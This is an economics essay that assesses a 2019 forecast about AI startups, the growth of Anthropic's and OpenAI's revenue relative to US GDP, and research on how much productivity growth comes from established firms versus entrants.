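These prices are rough, though. Nasdaq Private Market (2026) put Tanium's shares at $3.70 in October 2026, a third above Stock Analysis's price six weeks earlier. OpenAI's valuation rests on an $11 billion investment that buys less than 1% of the company. Reuters reports that OpenAI had hoped to raise up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Even at half of its $1.25 trillion valuation, OpenAI would make up 72% of the five companies' value. CrowdStrike's shares fell more than 8% before the market opened on the day it announced a $43.9 billion takeover of Zscaler, another security company, according to ABC News' *Crowdstrike to acquire Zscaler in $44B deal* (2026).

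The starting values are even less reliable. Funk lists $1 billion as OpenAI's valuation in his table but describes it as funding in his text. A company is usually worth much more than the money it has raised, so the true increase is probably well below 1,250 times. An early shareholder's gain would be smaller still, because OpenAI has issued many new shares since.

Other figures were already out of date. Automation Anywhere's $2.6 billion valuation dates from November 2018, and Access IPOs reports that investors valued the company at $7.3 billion a year later, just before the article appeared. It has since lost nearly three quarters of that value. CrowdStrike had gone public in June 2019 at roughly twice the value in the table, although Funk wrote that all the companies were private except the two that had been acquired.

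### How well the forecast has done

Funk doubted that any company on the list would noticeably raise American productivity, and for nearly all of them there is no sign that they have. Their sales are too small to make it likely. Tanium's customers, for example, would have to gain more than 460 times what they pay the company to raise US GDP by 1%. Customers often gain more than they pay, but rarely anywhere near that much.

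Even CrowdStrike, a huge success for its investors, is small by this measure. Its revenue in the latest quarter was $1.58 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St. That is about $6.3 billion a year, or 0.02% of US GDP. Its rise also fits Funk's argument about security. ABC News links the Zscaler deal to a run of serious hacks and to warnings that AI helps attackers find software flaws. CrowdStrike's newest product line protects AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue within about a year. If AI makes attacks cheaper, security companies can grow very quickly without making their customers more productive. The spending is not wasted, because customers would be worse off without protection, but it is a poor sign of economic progress.

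The forecast did badly on OpenAI, whose commercial success surely came sooner than Funk meant by "many years". The company began selling access to its language models in June 2020, four months after the article's update, and released ChatGPT in November 2022. By late 2026 it was selling tens of billions of dollars of services a year.

His reasoning about OpenAI was weak even given what he could have known in 2019. He inferred from a slogan how long its products would take, but a company's mission may be vague either because it has no idea what to sell or because its technology has so many possible uses that naming one would be misleading. It was more reasonable to doubt that OpenAI would succeed.

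He also misjudged where the exceptional companies would come from. OpenAI and CrowdStrike were among the 17 in basic computing, the group whose size he took as a sign of delay. He thought other companies would have to turn basic AI tools into products before many people could use them, but ChatGPT added little to a language model, and the public adopted it at once. His favourite group, robotic process automation, has had a mixed record. Automation Anywhere is still winning customers, and in July its *Press room* (2026) announced the largest deal of its kind in the company's history. Mathew (2026) relays a report that it was in talks in January to buy C3.AI, a listed AI company. But investors think much less of Automation Anywhere than they did in 2019. One possible reason is that general AI models can now do some of the same office work. If so, Funk correctly predicted which tasks AI would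 automate but not who would sell the software.

His evidence also does not fully support his conclusion. He looked at the companies one at a time, found good reasons to doubt each, and concluded that he could not be confident in any of them. But if each of the 40 had an independent 1% chance of transforming the economy, the chance that at least one would do so was 33%. He gave no probabilities, so we can't tell whether he would have accepted a figure like that. He also set no threshold for a "big boost", which makes the forecast hard to score even after the decade is over.

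Funk's claim was about output and productivity in the decade to the end of 2029, so OpenAI's sales do not settle it. Labour productivity has grown 2.2% a year in the business cycle that began as he was writing, compared with about 1.5% in the previous one, from 2007 to 2019. Even if AI had caused the entire increase, which nobody has shown, that would be less than half the rise needed to double the growth rate. So far, Funk has been closer to the truth about the whole economy than Accenture's forecast, though that forecast runs to 2035.

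ACM SIGAI suggested waiting until 2030 to 2035 to judge claims that AI would dramatically affect productivity. It reasoned that a large effect would take at least a decade, because a startup first needs time to succeed and a new technology then takes about seven years to spread from its first users to its last. Seven years from ChatGPT's release would be late 2029. By that reckoning, the claim that OpenAI would need many years to make something useful had proved wrong by 2022, but it is still too early to say that its products will not raise productivity much by 2030.

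### Why a list of well-funded startups is a biased sample

The typical company on Funk's list was about eight years old, and only seven of the 40 had started in 2015 or later. The low closure rate is therefore very weak evidence about the prospects of an AI startup that has just raised its first round.

The list is also too pessimistic because a high valuation was one way to get on it. Companies reach high valuations partly by being good and partly because some investors are too optimistic about them. A group chosen for high valuations will therefore contain an unusually large share of overvalued companies, and some of those valuations will later fall even if nothing goes wrong with AI. Indigo Agriculture may be an example. It has raised $1.4 billion in total, according to TrueUp, about seven times its estimated value in July 2026. Its decline is evidence partly about how investors priced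 startups in the late 2010s and partly about what AI can do for farming.

The list also left out AI inside established firms. ACM SIGAI criticised Funk for treating startups, rather than established industry and government laboratories, as the main source of economic change. Only one startup on the list was developing driverless passenger cars, and Funk took this as a sign that such cars were far off. But Waymo, a leading developer, belonged to Alphabet, so it could not have qualified. A list of startups cannot show whether a field has few of them because the technology is not ready or because established firms are already doing the work.

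The list also could not include companies founded later, such as Anthropic, which a group of former OpenAI employees started in 2021. In November 2026, Reuters reported that some investors valued its planned stock market listing at about $1.5 trillion, down from earlier expectations of roughly $2 trillion. That is about the combined value of the five companies in the value table.

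## How long a successful startup takes to become large relative to the economy

A young company's sales take years to become large, even though investors can value it at more than a trillion dollars in a single day. Annual sales of $1 million equal about one part in 32 million of US GDP. Even if a startup that size succeeds, it has to grow a great deal before it could be visible in national statistics.

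### The arithmetic of growth

If sales grow at a constant yearly rate g, then after T years they equal the starting sales multiplied by (1 + g)^T. Setting this equal to a target and solving for T gives:

T = ln(target / start) / ln(1 + g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a startup has sales of $1 million and the target is 1% of US GDP, or about $325 billion. The target is 325,000 times the starting sales, and ln(325,000) is about 12.7. If sales double every year, g is 1 and ln(2) is 0.69, so the startup reaches the target in 18.3 years. If sales triple every year, it takes 11.6 years.

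| Yearly growth in sales | Years from $1 million to 0.1% of GDP | Years from $1 million to 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26 | 31 |
| Doubling | 15 | 18 |
| Tripling | 9.5 | 12 |
| Tenfold | 4.5 | 5.5 |

A company growing at a constant rate takes the same time for every tenfold increase in sales. If its sales double each year, it needs 3.3 years to go from $1 million to $10 million, and also 3.3 years to go from 0.1% of GDP to 1%.

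GDP also grows in the meantime, which lengthens these times. Dividing (1 + g) by one plus the growth rate of GDP in current dollars accounts for this. If that rate is 5%, the times rise only slightly, from 18.3 years to 19.7 and from 11.6 to 12.1.

Slowing growth matters much more, so a startup's eventual size depends more on how long it can keep growing fast than on how fast it grows at first. Suppose a startup with $1 million of sales triples them in its first year, a growth rate of 200%, and the rate then falls by a fifth each year, to 160%, then 128%. In its tenth year the company would still be growing 27%, faster than most businesses. But its sales would never exceed $1.1 billion, or about 0.003% of today's GDP.

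### How long earlier companies took

The table shows when the worldwide sales of five very successful American companies first reached 0.1% of US GDP. The sales figures come from the companies' annual reports and, for Ford, from histories of the company.

| Company | Founded | First year at 0.1% of US GDP | Sales that year | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 1903 | 1912 | $42 million | 9 |
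| Google | 1998 | 2007 | $16.6 billion | 9 |
| Facebook | 2004 | 2016 | $27.6 billion | 12 |
| Amazon | 1994 | 2007 | $14.8 billion | 13 |
| Microsoft | 1975 | 1996 | $8.7 billion | 21 |

These are some of the fastest-growing companies in history, and almost all other startups take longer or never become that large. Counting from the founding date can also understate the time it took. Ford Motor was Henry Ford's third car company, so he had been trying for more than nine years.

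All five slowed down as they grew. Google's sales more than tripled in 2003, then grew 118% in 2004 and 56% in 2007. Amazon's sales took another 11 years to grow from 0.1% of GDP to 1%, which they reached in 2018. Sales at Google's parent company, Alphabet, took another 14 years and reached 1% in 2021. If sales had doubled every year, the same growth would have taken each company a little over three years. Microsoft was still slightly below 1% in its 2025 fiscal year, half a century after its founding.

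### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has grown faster than any of them. It started in 2021, and its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is already about 0.1% of a full year's GDP, a share that Anthropic reached in five years and Ford and Google reached in nine. By the five-year cutoff that some studies use, Anthropic now counts as an established firm.

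AI companies usually measure their size by run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The table shows Anthropic's. The first three figures come from *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the May figure from Fortune (2026), and the July figure from Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026).

| Date | Anthropic's run-rate revenue |
|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about $1 billion |
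| End of 2025 | $9 billion |
| April 2026 | above $30 billion |
| May 2026 | $47 billion |
| July 2026 | above $65 billion |
| End of October 2026 | about $81 billion |

This is growth of about elevenfold a year for 22 months, far above the tripling that already looks optimistic in the formula. It surprised people who were following the industry closely, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Fortune in late 2025 that the company's revenue might well pass OpenAI's within a year. By August 2026 it had, at least by the two companies' own ways of counting.

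OpenAI looks less unusual if one counts from its founding as a non-profit research laboratory in December 2015. 董's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* cites a Bloomberg report that the company expects revenue of about $35 billion for 2026. It would then have taken 11 years to reach 0.1% of GDP, longer than Google and slightly less than Facebook. But OpenAI sold nothing for its first four years. Counted from June 2020, when it began selling access to its models, it would have taken six years. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put its revenue run rate at about $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, so it roughly tripled each year.

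Anthropic grew quickly partly because it could use what established firms had already built. Ford had to build a huge factory at Highland Park before it could sell cars in large numbers. Anthropic rents most of its computers, and Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that its capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026. It also sells through Amazon and Google, which already had contracts with many of the businesses it wanted to reach. 龙 reports in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* that these two companies brought in 11% of its sales in 2023 and 47% in 2025.

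### Signs of slowing

Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Reuters figures cited in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). It rose to $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $16.96 billion in the third, according to the company's amended filing for its stock market listing, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The third-quarter figure is slightly above the $16.8 billion that Anthropic had told investors in October. Quarterly growth therefore slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The increase in dollars also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion, the first time it had shrunk, according to *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

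The run rate suggests the same. It rose about 25% between July and October, a pace that would still more than double it in a year. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, highlights the filing's warning that growth may slow sharply.

Some of the slowdown comes from lower prices. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Customers' use of the models must therefore have grown faster than their spending.

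OpenAI has slowed more abruptly. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). It had grown about 50% between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" and that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter.

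Two flat months are weak evidence about OpenAI and weaker evidence about the AI industry. Forlini attributes the problem partly to a poorly received model and reports that Google's newest model is gaining market share. If customers are moving from OpenAI to its competitors, total spending on AI could still be rising quickly.

Anthropic needs to quadruple its October run rate to reach 1% of US GDP. By the formula's rough estimate, that takes about two years if its sales double every year. If they grow 28% a year, as Amazon's did on average while rising from 0.1% to 1% of GDP, it takes almost six years, or about seven if GDP keeps growing at 5%. Even at the slower rate, Anthropic would get there about 12 years after its founding, half as long as Amazon took.

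Most of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contracts and could leave, while the company has committed to about $900 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. But according to Rijo, customers who were already paying a year earlier had increased their spending about ninefold by September 2026. That suggests they have found the product useful, or at least that few have stopped using it.

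### Two ways of counting the same sale

OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are not directly comparable because the companies record some sales through partners differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company, which rents out computing and software over the internet. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share for certain partner sales. Accounting rules allow both methods, depending on which company is responsible for delivering the service and controls the relationship with the customer.

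The difference caused confusion in autumn 2026, when news outlets reported that OpenAI's run rate was $70 billion in September and then $50 billion in October. Mills explains that the higher figure came from information given to investors, which counted partner sales in full to allow a comparison with Anthropic. Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, relays another explanation, a miscalculation. The Nasdaq stock index fell 1.25% on the news, although OpenAI's sales had not changed.

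OpenAI has complained that Anthropic's method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, though the effect seems fairly small as a share of the total. In 2025 Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about 16 cents for each dollar of sales they brought in. Those sales were 47% of its revenue, so subtracting the payments would have lowered the total by 7.6%. If the same proportions hold today, Anthropic's $81 billion would become about $75 billion. Switching to Anthropic's method adds $20 billion to $50 billion to OpenAI's revenue, presumably because OpenAI's partners keep a much larger part of what customers pay.

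Run rates also make a growing company look larger than its accounts do. Anthropic's run rate had passed $9 billion by the end of 2025, but its revenue that year was about $4.6 billion. Calculating a run rate leaves room for judgement. Anthropic annualizes 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions, and no outside party has verified the result. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its own figure.

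### What share of the economy this is

Together the two run rates come to about $131 billion, or 0.4% of US GDP. The share would be 0.38% if both companies left out their partners' cut and 0.46% if both included it, so the accounting method makes little difference at this scale. Their actual 2026 revenue will probably be nearly $90 billion, or 0.27% of GDP, assuming that Anthropic's fourth-quarter sales stay at October's pace.

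That is a very large amount for two companies that sold almost nothing six years earlier. But this compares only size, and their contribution to US output could be much smaller or larger.

The companies' share of GDP is smaller if one counts only their own value added, because they buy so much computing. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing and had revenue of $11.6 billion, according to Tully. That leaves $6 billion, before subtracting everything else it bought from other firms. At the same ratio, October's run rate of $81 billion would correspond to at most $42 billion of value added, or 0.13% of GDP. Value added was probably a smaller share of revenue in the third quarter, because Anthropic rented $5 billion of computing at short notice and paid more for it.

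OpenAI's value added may be close to zero or even negative. Forlini relays a report that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than its expected revenue for the year. The effect on its value added depends on what it spends the money on, since wages count as value added and purchased computing does not. Part of what both companies pay for computing still counts towards US GDP, as value added at American cloud companies.

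Sales abroad complicate the comparison further. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. These sales add to US exports, but if a German insurer uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to process claims faster, productivity rises in Germany.

Customers' gains could easily outweigh all of this, but revenue doesn't measure them directly. Suppose American businesses account for two thirds of the $131 billion, or about $87 billion. If each dollar they spend lets them produce $3 more with the same staff and equipment, their output rises by about $260 billion, or 0.8% of GDP. If each dollar lets them produce only 50 cents more, output rises by 0.13% of GDP and the customers lose money. Sales would look the same in both cases, at least until disappointed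 customers cancel.

Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore strong evidence that a startup can become large within a few years, and a forecast that rules this out because Microsoft took 21 years would be a bad one. The two companies' growth is much weaker evidence that AI has already raised national productivity by a comparable amount.

### Whether AI speeds up startups in general

Both companies sell AI, while most startups can only use it. If AI made ordinary startups grow much faster, the times in the first table would be too long for many of them, and their combined growth could matter more to the economy than two exceptional cases.

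The best evidence so far comes from *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), an experiment by researchers at INSEAD and Harvard Business School's Digital Data Design Institute. It involved 515 young, fast-growing companies from around the world in a three-month training programme. About half had already launched a product, and about a third had revenue.

All 515 companies received access to leading AI models, credits to use them, and technical training. The researchers also showed some of the companies, chosen at random, how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. They wanted to know whether companies fail to benefit from AI because they don't know where in the business to use it. For example, a startup might use AI to write code faster but overlook that it could now build several prototypes and test them all with customers.

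The companies that received this extra information found 44% more uses for AI than the comparison group, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks and were 18% more likely to gain paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times as high.

That is a very large effect for something so cheap, and random assignment makes it unlikely that it arose because better companies chose the better programme. The revenue result is less solid than the others because it came mainly from companies near the top of the distribution, as the blogger thinkingaides points out in *The Mapping Problem*, and averages that depend on a few companies are usually imprecise. Companies that were doing well at the start did not gain more than the rest.

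If a gain of this size happens once and the company then grows at its old rate, the formula implies that it reaches a given size ln(1.9) / ln(1 + g) years sooner. For a company that doubles its sales every year, this is about 11 months, which shortens the time to reach 1% of GDP from 18 years to a little over 17. A lasting increase in the growth rate would save far more time, but nobody can tell the two apart after a few months.

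The experiment also does not measure how much AI itself helps startups, because the comparison group had AI too. AI's effect could be larger than 1.9 times if the comparison group also gained a lot from it, or smaller if a company with AI but no guidance does worse than one without AI. The results apply most directly to startups whose founders were keen enough to join a programme about AI, and much less to a hospital or a steelworks.

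Higher revenue at these companies also does not necessarily mean higher output in the economy. Many had no sales when they joined, so even a large percentage gain may be a small amount of money. And some of the new customers may have come from competitors, whose sales would have fallen by a similar amount.

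## How much productivity growth comes from established firms

Established firms, meaning those at least about five years old, produced somewhere between half and four fifths of US productivity growth from the early 1980s to 2013. The range is wide because economists can't observe innovation directly across a whole economy and have to infer it. The age cutoff also affects the estimate. Google turned five in 2003, when its sales were still far below 0.1% of GDP, so almost everything it has done since counts as the work of an established firm.

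### Three kinds of innovation and the jobs they move

The best-known estimate comes from Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019), in *How Destructive is Innovation?* They used the Census Bureau's employment records for private businesses outside farming, mining and education to estimate the mixture of innovations that best explains which firms gained jobs and which lost them. They chose employment records because they wanted to cover services as well as manufacturing. Many innovative firms outside manufacturing never file patents, and no dataset lists every product that American firms sell.

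They distinguish three kinds of innovation. In creative destruction, a firm makes a better version of a rival's product and takes over its market, as Netflix did with the video rental chain Blockbuster. In own-product improvement, a firm improves a product it already sells. A new variety is a product that does not take over any existing product's market. In retail and other services, a "product" can be a single site, such as a new Walmart store.

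They also distinguish two kinds of firm. Entrants are firms whose oldest site opened less than five years ago, and all others are established.

Changes in employment can be used to infer innovation, because buyers switch to better products and the firms making those products hire more workers. In the model, the number of workers who make a product is proportional to q^(σ − 1), where q is the product's quality and σ measures how readily buyers switch between products. Garcia-Macia and colleagues set σ at 4, so a product that becomes 10% better relative to the rest gains 33% more workers, since 1.1³ is about 1.33. A firm that doesn't improve its products loses workers gradually, because other firms' progress pushes up wages.

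Each combination of firm and innovation should therefore leave its own pattern of job changes.

| Kind of innovation | By entrants | By established firms |
|---|---|---|
| Creative destruction | A new firm appears, and an older one shrinks sharply or closes | One older firm grows a lot, and another shrinks sharply or closes |
| New varieties | A new firm appears, and no rival loses many jobs | A firm grows as it ages, and no rival loses many jobs |
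| Own-product improvement | Impossible, since entrants have no earlier product | Many firms gain or lose a few jobs |

*Does Creative Destruction Really Drive Economic Growth?* (2017), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, illustrates the difference with a retailer. Upgrading a shop changes its staff numbers a little, while opening a new shop that drives out a competitor moves a whole shop's worth of jobs from one firm to another.

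Creative destruction alone cannot explain the data. In the simplest version of the theory, a firm's size depends only on how many products it has, and it closes once rivals have taken all of them. Firms of above-average size were about 16 times as large as the others. If a firm with one product has a one in three chance of closing within five years, a firm with 16 products has a chance of (1/3)^16, or about one in 43 million. But about 6% of the large firms closed each year, compared with about 8% of the small ones. Own-product improvement alone cannot explain the data either, because then no firm would open or close.

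### A small example

Suppose 100 firms each make one product and employ 100 workers. Five years later, productivity has risen by 8%. New firms of about the same size have replaced 20 of the original firms. Another five have closed, and five have doubled in size. The remaining 70 have gained or lost only a few workers.

The job changes point to 25 takeovers, 20 by entrants and five by established firms. If each takeover made the product 8% better, they account for a quarter of the growth, or 2 percentage points. The other 6 points must have come from improvements of about 8% to each of the 75 products that stayed with their owners. Established firms therefore made 80 of the 100 improvements and account for 80% of the growth.

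For the 25 takeovers to explain all the growth, each would have had to make its product about 27% better. Since 1.27³ is about 2, the entrants would then employ about twice as many people as firms that did not improve their products. They don't, so most of the growth must have come from somewhere else. But nobody observed the 75 improvements, and the argument depends on the assumed link between quality and jobs.

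### The estimates

Garcia-Macia and colleagues did the same thing with ten statistics, including the rates at which firms created and destroyed jobs, entrants' share of employment, and the closure rates of large and small firms. They simulated an economy and adjusted its rates of innovation until the simulated statistics came close to the real ones. Those rates determine growth through a formula, shown here without a negligible term for products that disappear:

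(1 + g)³ = 1 + own-product improvement + creative destruction + new varieties

Here g is growth in total factor productivity over five years, and the exponent is σ − 1. For 1983 to 1993, they estimated that in five years owners improved 69.1% of products, other established firms improved and took over 9.4%, and entrants took over 21.5%. The average improvement was 7.5%, which multiplies the number of workers by about 1.244. Entrants also added new varieties equal to 11.8% of existing products, but each counted for only 31% as much as an average product. The three terms are then:

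- own-product improvement: 0.691 × 0.244 = 0.169
- creative destruction: (0.094 + 0.215) × 0.244 = 0.075
- new varieties: 0.118 × 0.31 = 0.037

They add up to 0.281, and the cube root of 1.281 is 1.086. Productivity therefore grew 8.6% in five years, or about 1.66% a year, which matches the official figure. Firms' improvements to their own products accounted for 60% of the total. The published shares differ slightly from this rough calculation.

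| Source of productivity growth | 1983–1993 | 1993–2003 | 2003–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants: creative destruction | 19.1% | 14.4% | 16.1% |
| Entrants: new varieties | 13.4% | 8.6% | 4.6% |
| Established firms: creative destruction | 8.4% | 13.6% | 6.6% |
| Established firms: own-product improvement | 59.1% | 63.5% | 72.7% |
| **All established firms** | **67.5%** | **77.0%** | **79.2%** |
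| Productivity growth per year | 1.66% | 2.30% | 1.32% |

Established firms' share of productivity growth rose between the first decade and the last because entrants contributed less. Entrants' contribution fell by half, from 0.54 percentage points a year to 0.27, as their share of employment fell from 23.5% to 15.5%. Established firms did not innovate faster, and their contribution went from about 1.1 points a year to 1.0.

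Information and communication technology differed somewhat while it was improving fastest, because creative destruction accounted for more of its growth. Productivity in that industry grew 11.8% a year from 1983 to 1993, 26.4% in the next decade and 10.0% in the one after. The share of growth from creative destruction rose from 17% to 36%, then fell to 15%. By these figures, creative destruction accounts for about half of the acceleration, and firms' improvements to their own products for nearly all the rest. Garcia-Macia and colleagues warn that their method assumes steady growth within each decade, which poorly describes an industry that sped up and then slowed down.

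### How well jobs measure innovation

A firm can improve its product without hiring, for example by automating its factory. It can also shrink for reasons unrelated to innovation, such as the death of its owner, and the method would then misclassify the decline as creative destruction.

Garcia-Macia and colleagues tested the result in several ways. Leaving out sites that changed owners through mergers lowered the share of creative destruction in 2003–2013 from 22.7% to 19.7%. Measuring job changes over one year instead of five lowered it to 10.9% and raised own-product improvement from 72.7% to 83.4%. Using firms' value added instead of their jobs put creative destruction at 21.3%. Using their productivity raised creative destruction to 49.2% and lowered own-product improvement to 41.0%. This test is rough, because they had productivity data only for manufacturing and assumed that other industries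 would differ in the same way. They describe the results as robust to it, but that is too strong, because creative destruction replaces own-product improvement as the most important kind of innovation.

The additional creative destruction could come mostly from established firms taking business from one another, rather than from entrants. In manufacturing, entrants accounted for 3.8% of the jobs implied by productivity, compared with 5.6% of actual jobs.

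Patent data suggest something similar. Akcigit and Kerr (2018), in *Growth through Heterogeneous Innovations*, studied the 23,927 American firms that had employees and obtained at least one patent between 1982 and 1997. They separated internal innovation, in which a firm improves its existing products, from external innovation, in which it creates new products or captures other firms' markets. Established firms' external innovation accounted for 54.5% of growth, their internal innovation for 19.8%, and entrants for 25.7%.

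Established firms therefore account for 74.3% of growth, well within the range that Garcia-Macia and colleagues found. But firms' improvements to their own products account for only about a fifth of growth, whereas Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimated roughly two thirds. Part of the disagreement must come from the sample, which consists of patenting firms. About 14% of them had more than 500 employees at some point, compared with 0.3% of all firms. The sample also leaves out most restaurants and shops, which might improve steadily without inventing anything patentable.

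Patents are also an uneven measure of innovation. Argente, Baslandze and colleagues (2025), in *Patents to Products*, found that the link between a firm's patents and its new products weakens as firms get larger. They explain this with a model in which large firms have more reason to file patents to protect their position. Counting patents could therefore exaggerate how much large firms innovate. Akcigit and Kerr find that major inventions are relatively more common in small firms, and estimate that a major invention costs 25% more for a firm at the 90th percentile of size than for the median innovative firm.

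Records of actual products would be a better measure of innovation than jobs or patents, and they exist for French manufacturing. Berlingieri, De Ridder and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Destruction through Innovation Bursts*, found that 5% of firms were responsible for more than 76% of product creation, often by adding several products in quick succession. These bursts explain most of the variation in how fast firms grew. Garcia-Macia and colleagues assumed that a firm's chance of innovating rises steadily with its number of products, which does not fit well with such bursts. The French result doesn't measure how much growth comes from young firms, but it suggests that established firms as a group could account for a large share even if most of them innovate very little.

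### Where to draw the age line

OpenAI was nearly seven years old when it released ChatGPT. A future study with a five-year cutoff would count ChatGPT as an established firm's product, and any improvements in OpenAI's later models as own-product improvement. Both classifications would be correct under the study's definitions, but a reader who concluded from them that startups matter little would be mistaken.

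Garcia-Macia and colleagues chose five years partly because new firms need time to reach a size that reflects the quality of their products. They also made estimates from yearly job changes, which allow a finer division by age. The table shows these estimates for 2003–2013.

| Age of firm | Share of job creation | Share of productivity growth | Growth from firms up to this age |
|---|---|---|---|
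| Under 1 year | 31% | 9% | 9% |
| 1 to 5 years | 13% | 14% | 23% |
| 5 to 10 years | 11% | 14% | 37% |
| 10 to 15 years | 9% | 12% | 49% |
| Over 15 years | 36% | 51% | 100% |

Raising the age at which a firm counts as established from five years to 15 reduces established firms' share of productivity growth from 77% to 51%. The table also shows that job creation is a poor guide to which firms raise productivity. Firms in their first year accounted for 31% of new jobs but 9% of growth. A new firm that takes over a market has to hire all its workers, while an established firm that makes an equally large improvement to its own product may hire only a few.

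In later work with the economist Huiyu Li, Klenow produced a much higher estimate for young firms. According to VoxEU's *Innovative growth accounting*, a summary of their work, firms aged up to five years accounted for almost half of US productivity growth from 1982 to 2013, three times their share of employment. Firms in their first year had 3% of the jobs and contributed almost 30% of the growth, while firms aged one to five had 13% of the jobs and contributed about a fifth. Firms aged six or more had 83% of the jobs and contributed about half of the growth.

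The gap is largest for firms in their first year, at 9% in one estimate and almost 30% in the other. The periods differ, but not by enough to explain the gap, because entrants account for only about a quarter of growth in Garcia-Macia and colleagues' main estimates even over all three decades. Both estimates use the same census records and nearly the same cutoff, so most of the difference must come from how the two methods infer innovation from job changes. Klenow worked on both, so it is hard to dismiss either as the product of a fixed view about startups.

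The lower figure may be too low because young firms may be smaller than the quality of their products would suggest. They may not be able to borrow enough to expand, or they may need years to find customers. Garcia-Macia and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores such obstacles, and that these could last beyond a firm's fifth year. If a startup has a product twice as good as its rivals' but only ten employees, the method treats it as a minor innovator. When the startup expands at the age of eight, the method credits the innovation to an established firm.

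Alon, Berger and colleagues found in *Older and Slower* that productivity grows faster among young firms, but that nearly two thirds of this advantage disappears after five years and almost all of it after ten. The advantage comes almost entirely from weak firms closing and workers moving to better ones. A ten-year cutoff would therefore separate young firms from established ones more cleanly than a five-year cutoff, though it would still count most of Google's and Amazon's growth as coming from established firms.

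### What other firms gain from startups

All these shares credit an improvement to the firm that made it, even if that firm learned how from someone else. When an established firm copies a startup's idea, for example, the gain counts as the established firm's improvement to its own product. Garcia-Macia and colleagues assume that other firms learn as much from established firms' innovations as from entrants'. Akcigit and Kerr tested this assumption with patent citations in an early version of their research and concluded that entrants and small firms produce relatively larger benefits for others.

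Startups can also raise productivity by pushing established firms to improve. Klenow (2025), in *Sustained growth through creative destruction*, reports that among 159 US industries, those with more new firms and more job creation also had faster growth in output per hour. The new firms may have been better, or older firms may have improved their products to escape competition from the new ones. Fast technological progress may also attract new firms, so they could be partly a result of the growth.

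But startups also take profits from existing firms, which makes them look more valuable than they are. Klenow gives the example of a new company whose drug is 10% better than the existing one. The company may take all the profits in the market, although patients gain only the 10% improvement. According to Klenow, studies have consistently found that the benefits from shared knowledge are larger than this effect, so the economy has too little innovation without subsidies. But Adhami (2025), in *Quantifying Knowledge Spillovers Using Firm and Product Dynamics*, says that evidence on the size of those benefits remains limited. Nobody knows how much the shares of growth credited to entrants should rise to include those benefits.

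Another approach is to ask how much growth would disappear without the startups. In *Synergizing Ventures*, Akcigit, Dinlersoz and colleagues (2019) did this for venture capital, which went to about 0.1% of US startups in their data. They matched funded startups with unfunded ones of the same age and similar size in the same industry and state. In the ten years after funding, average employment rose by about 475% at the funded startups and 230% at the unfunded ones. The funded startups' patent counts also grew faster, and later patents disproportionately cited those of the most successful funded startups.

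They then built a model of the economy that reproduces these differences. In it, venture capitalists provide advice as well as money, which leads talented founders to attempt more ambitious innovations. If venture capitalists were only as effective as banks, economic growth would fall by 28%, from 1.80% to 1.30% a year, and after 30 years the economy would be about 14% smaller than otherwise.

This effect is surprisingly large for such a small group of firms, although it is easier to believe because many of the largest companies once had venture funding. Established firms could still account for a large share of productivity growth, because a startup funded in its first year does much of its growing after its fifth. But the figure depends heavily on the model, and it overstates venture capital's effect if investors chose startups that would have outgrown their matches anyway.

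### Five years and several decades

If firms older than about five years count as established, they account for at least half of productivity growth in every estimate. Their share is 68% to 79% in the three decades Garcia-Macia and colleagues studied, 74% among Akcigit and Kerr's patenting firms, and just over half in Klenow and Li's accounts. The estimates agree much less about how established firms produce this growth. The share of all growth that comes from firms improving their own products ranges from 20% to 83%, depending on the sample, on whether the study uses jobs, productivity or patents, and on whether it measures job changes over one year or five. The evidence is therefore stronger that established firms produce most growth over a few years than that they do so by improving what they already sell.

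Young firms matter much more over several decades, because some firms that were startups at the beginning are established by the end. Even in Garcia-Macia and colleagues' yearly estimates, which give young firms a smaller share of growth than Klenow and Li's do, firms under 15 years old supplied about half of growth in 2003–2013. Firms under 30 must have supplied more, since some firms in the oldest group were between 15 and 30.

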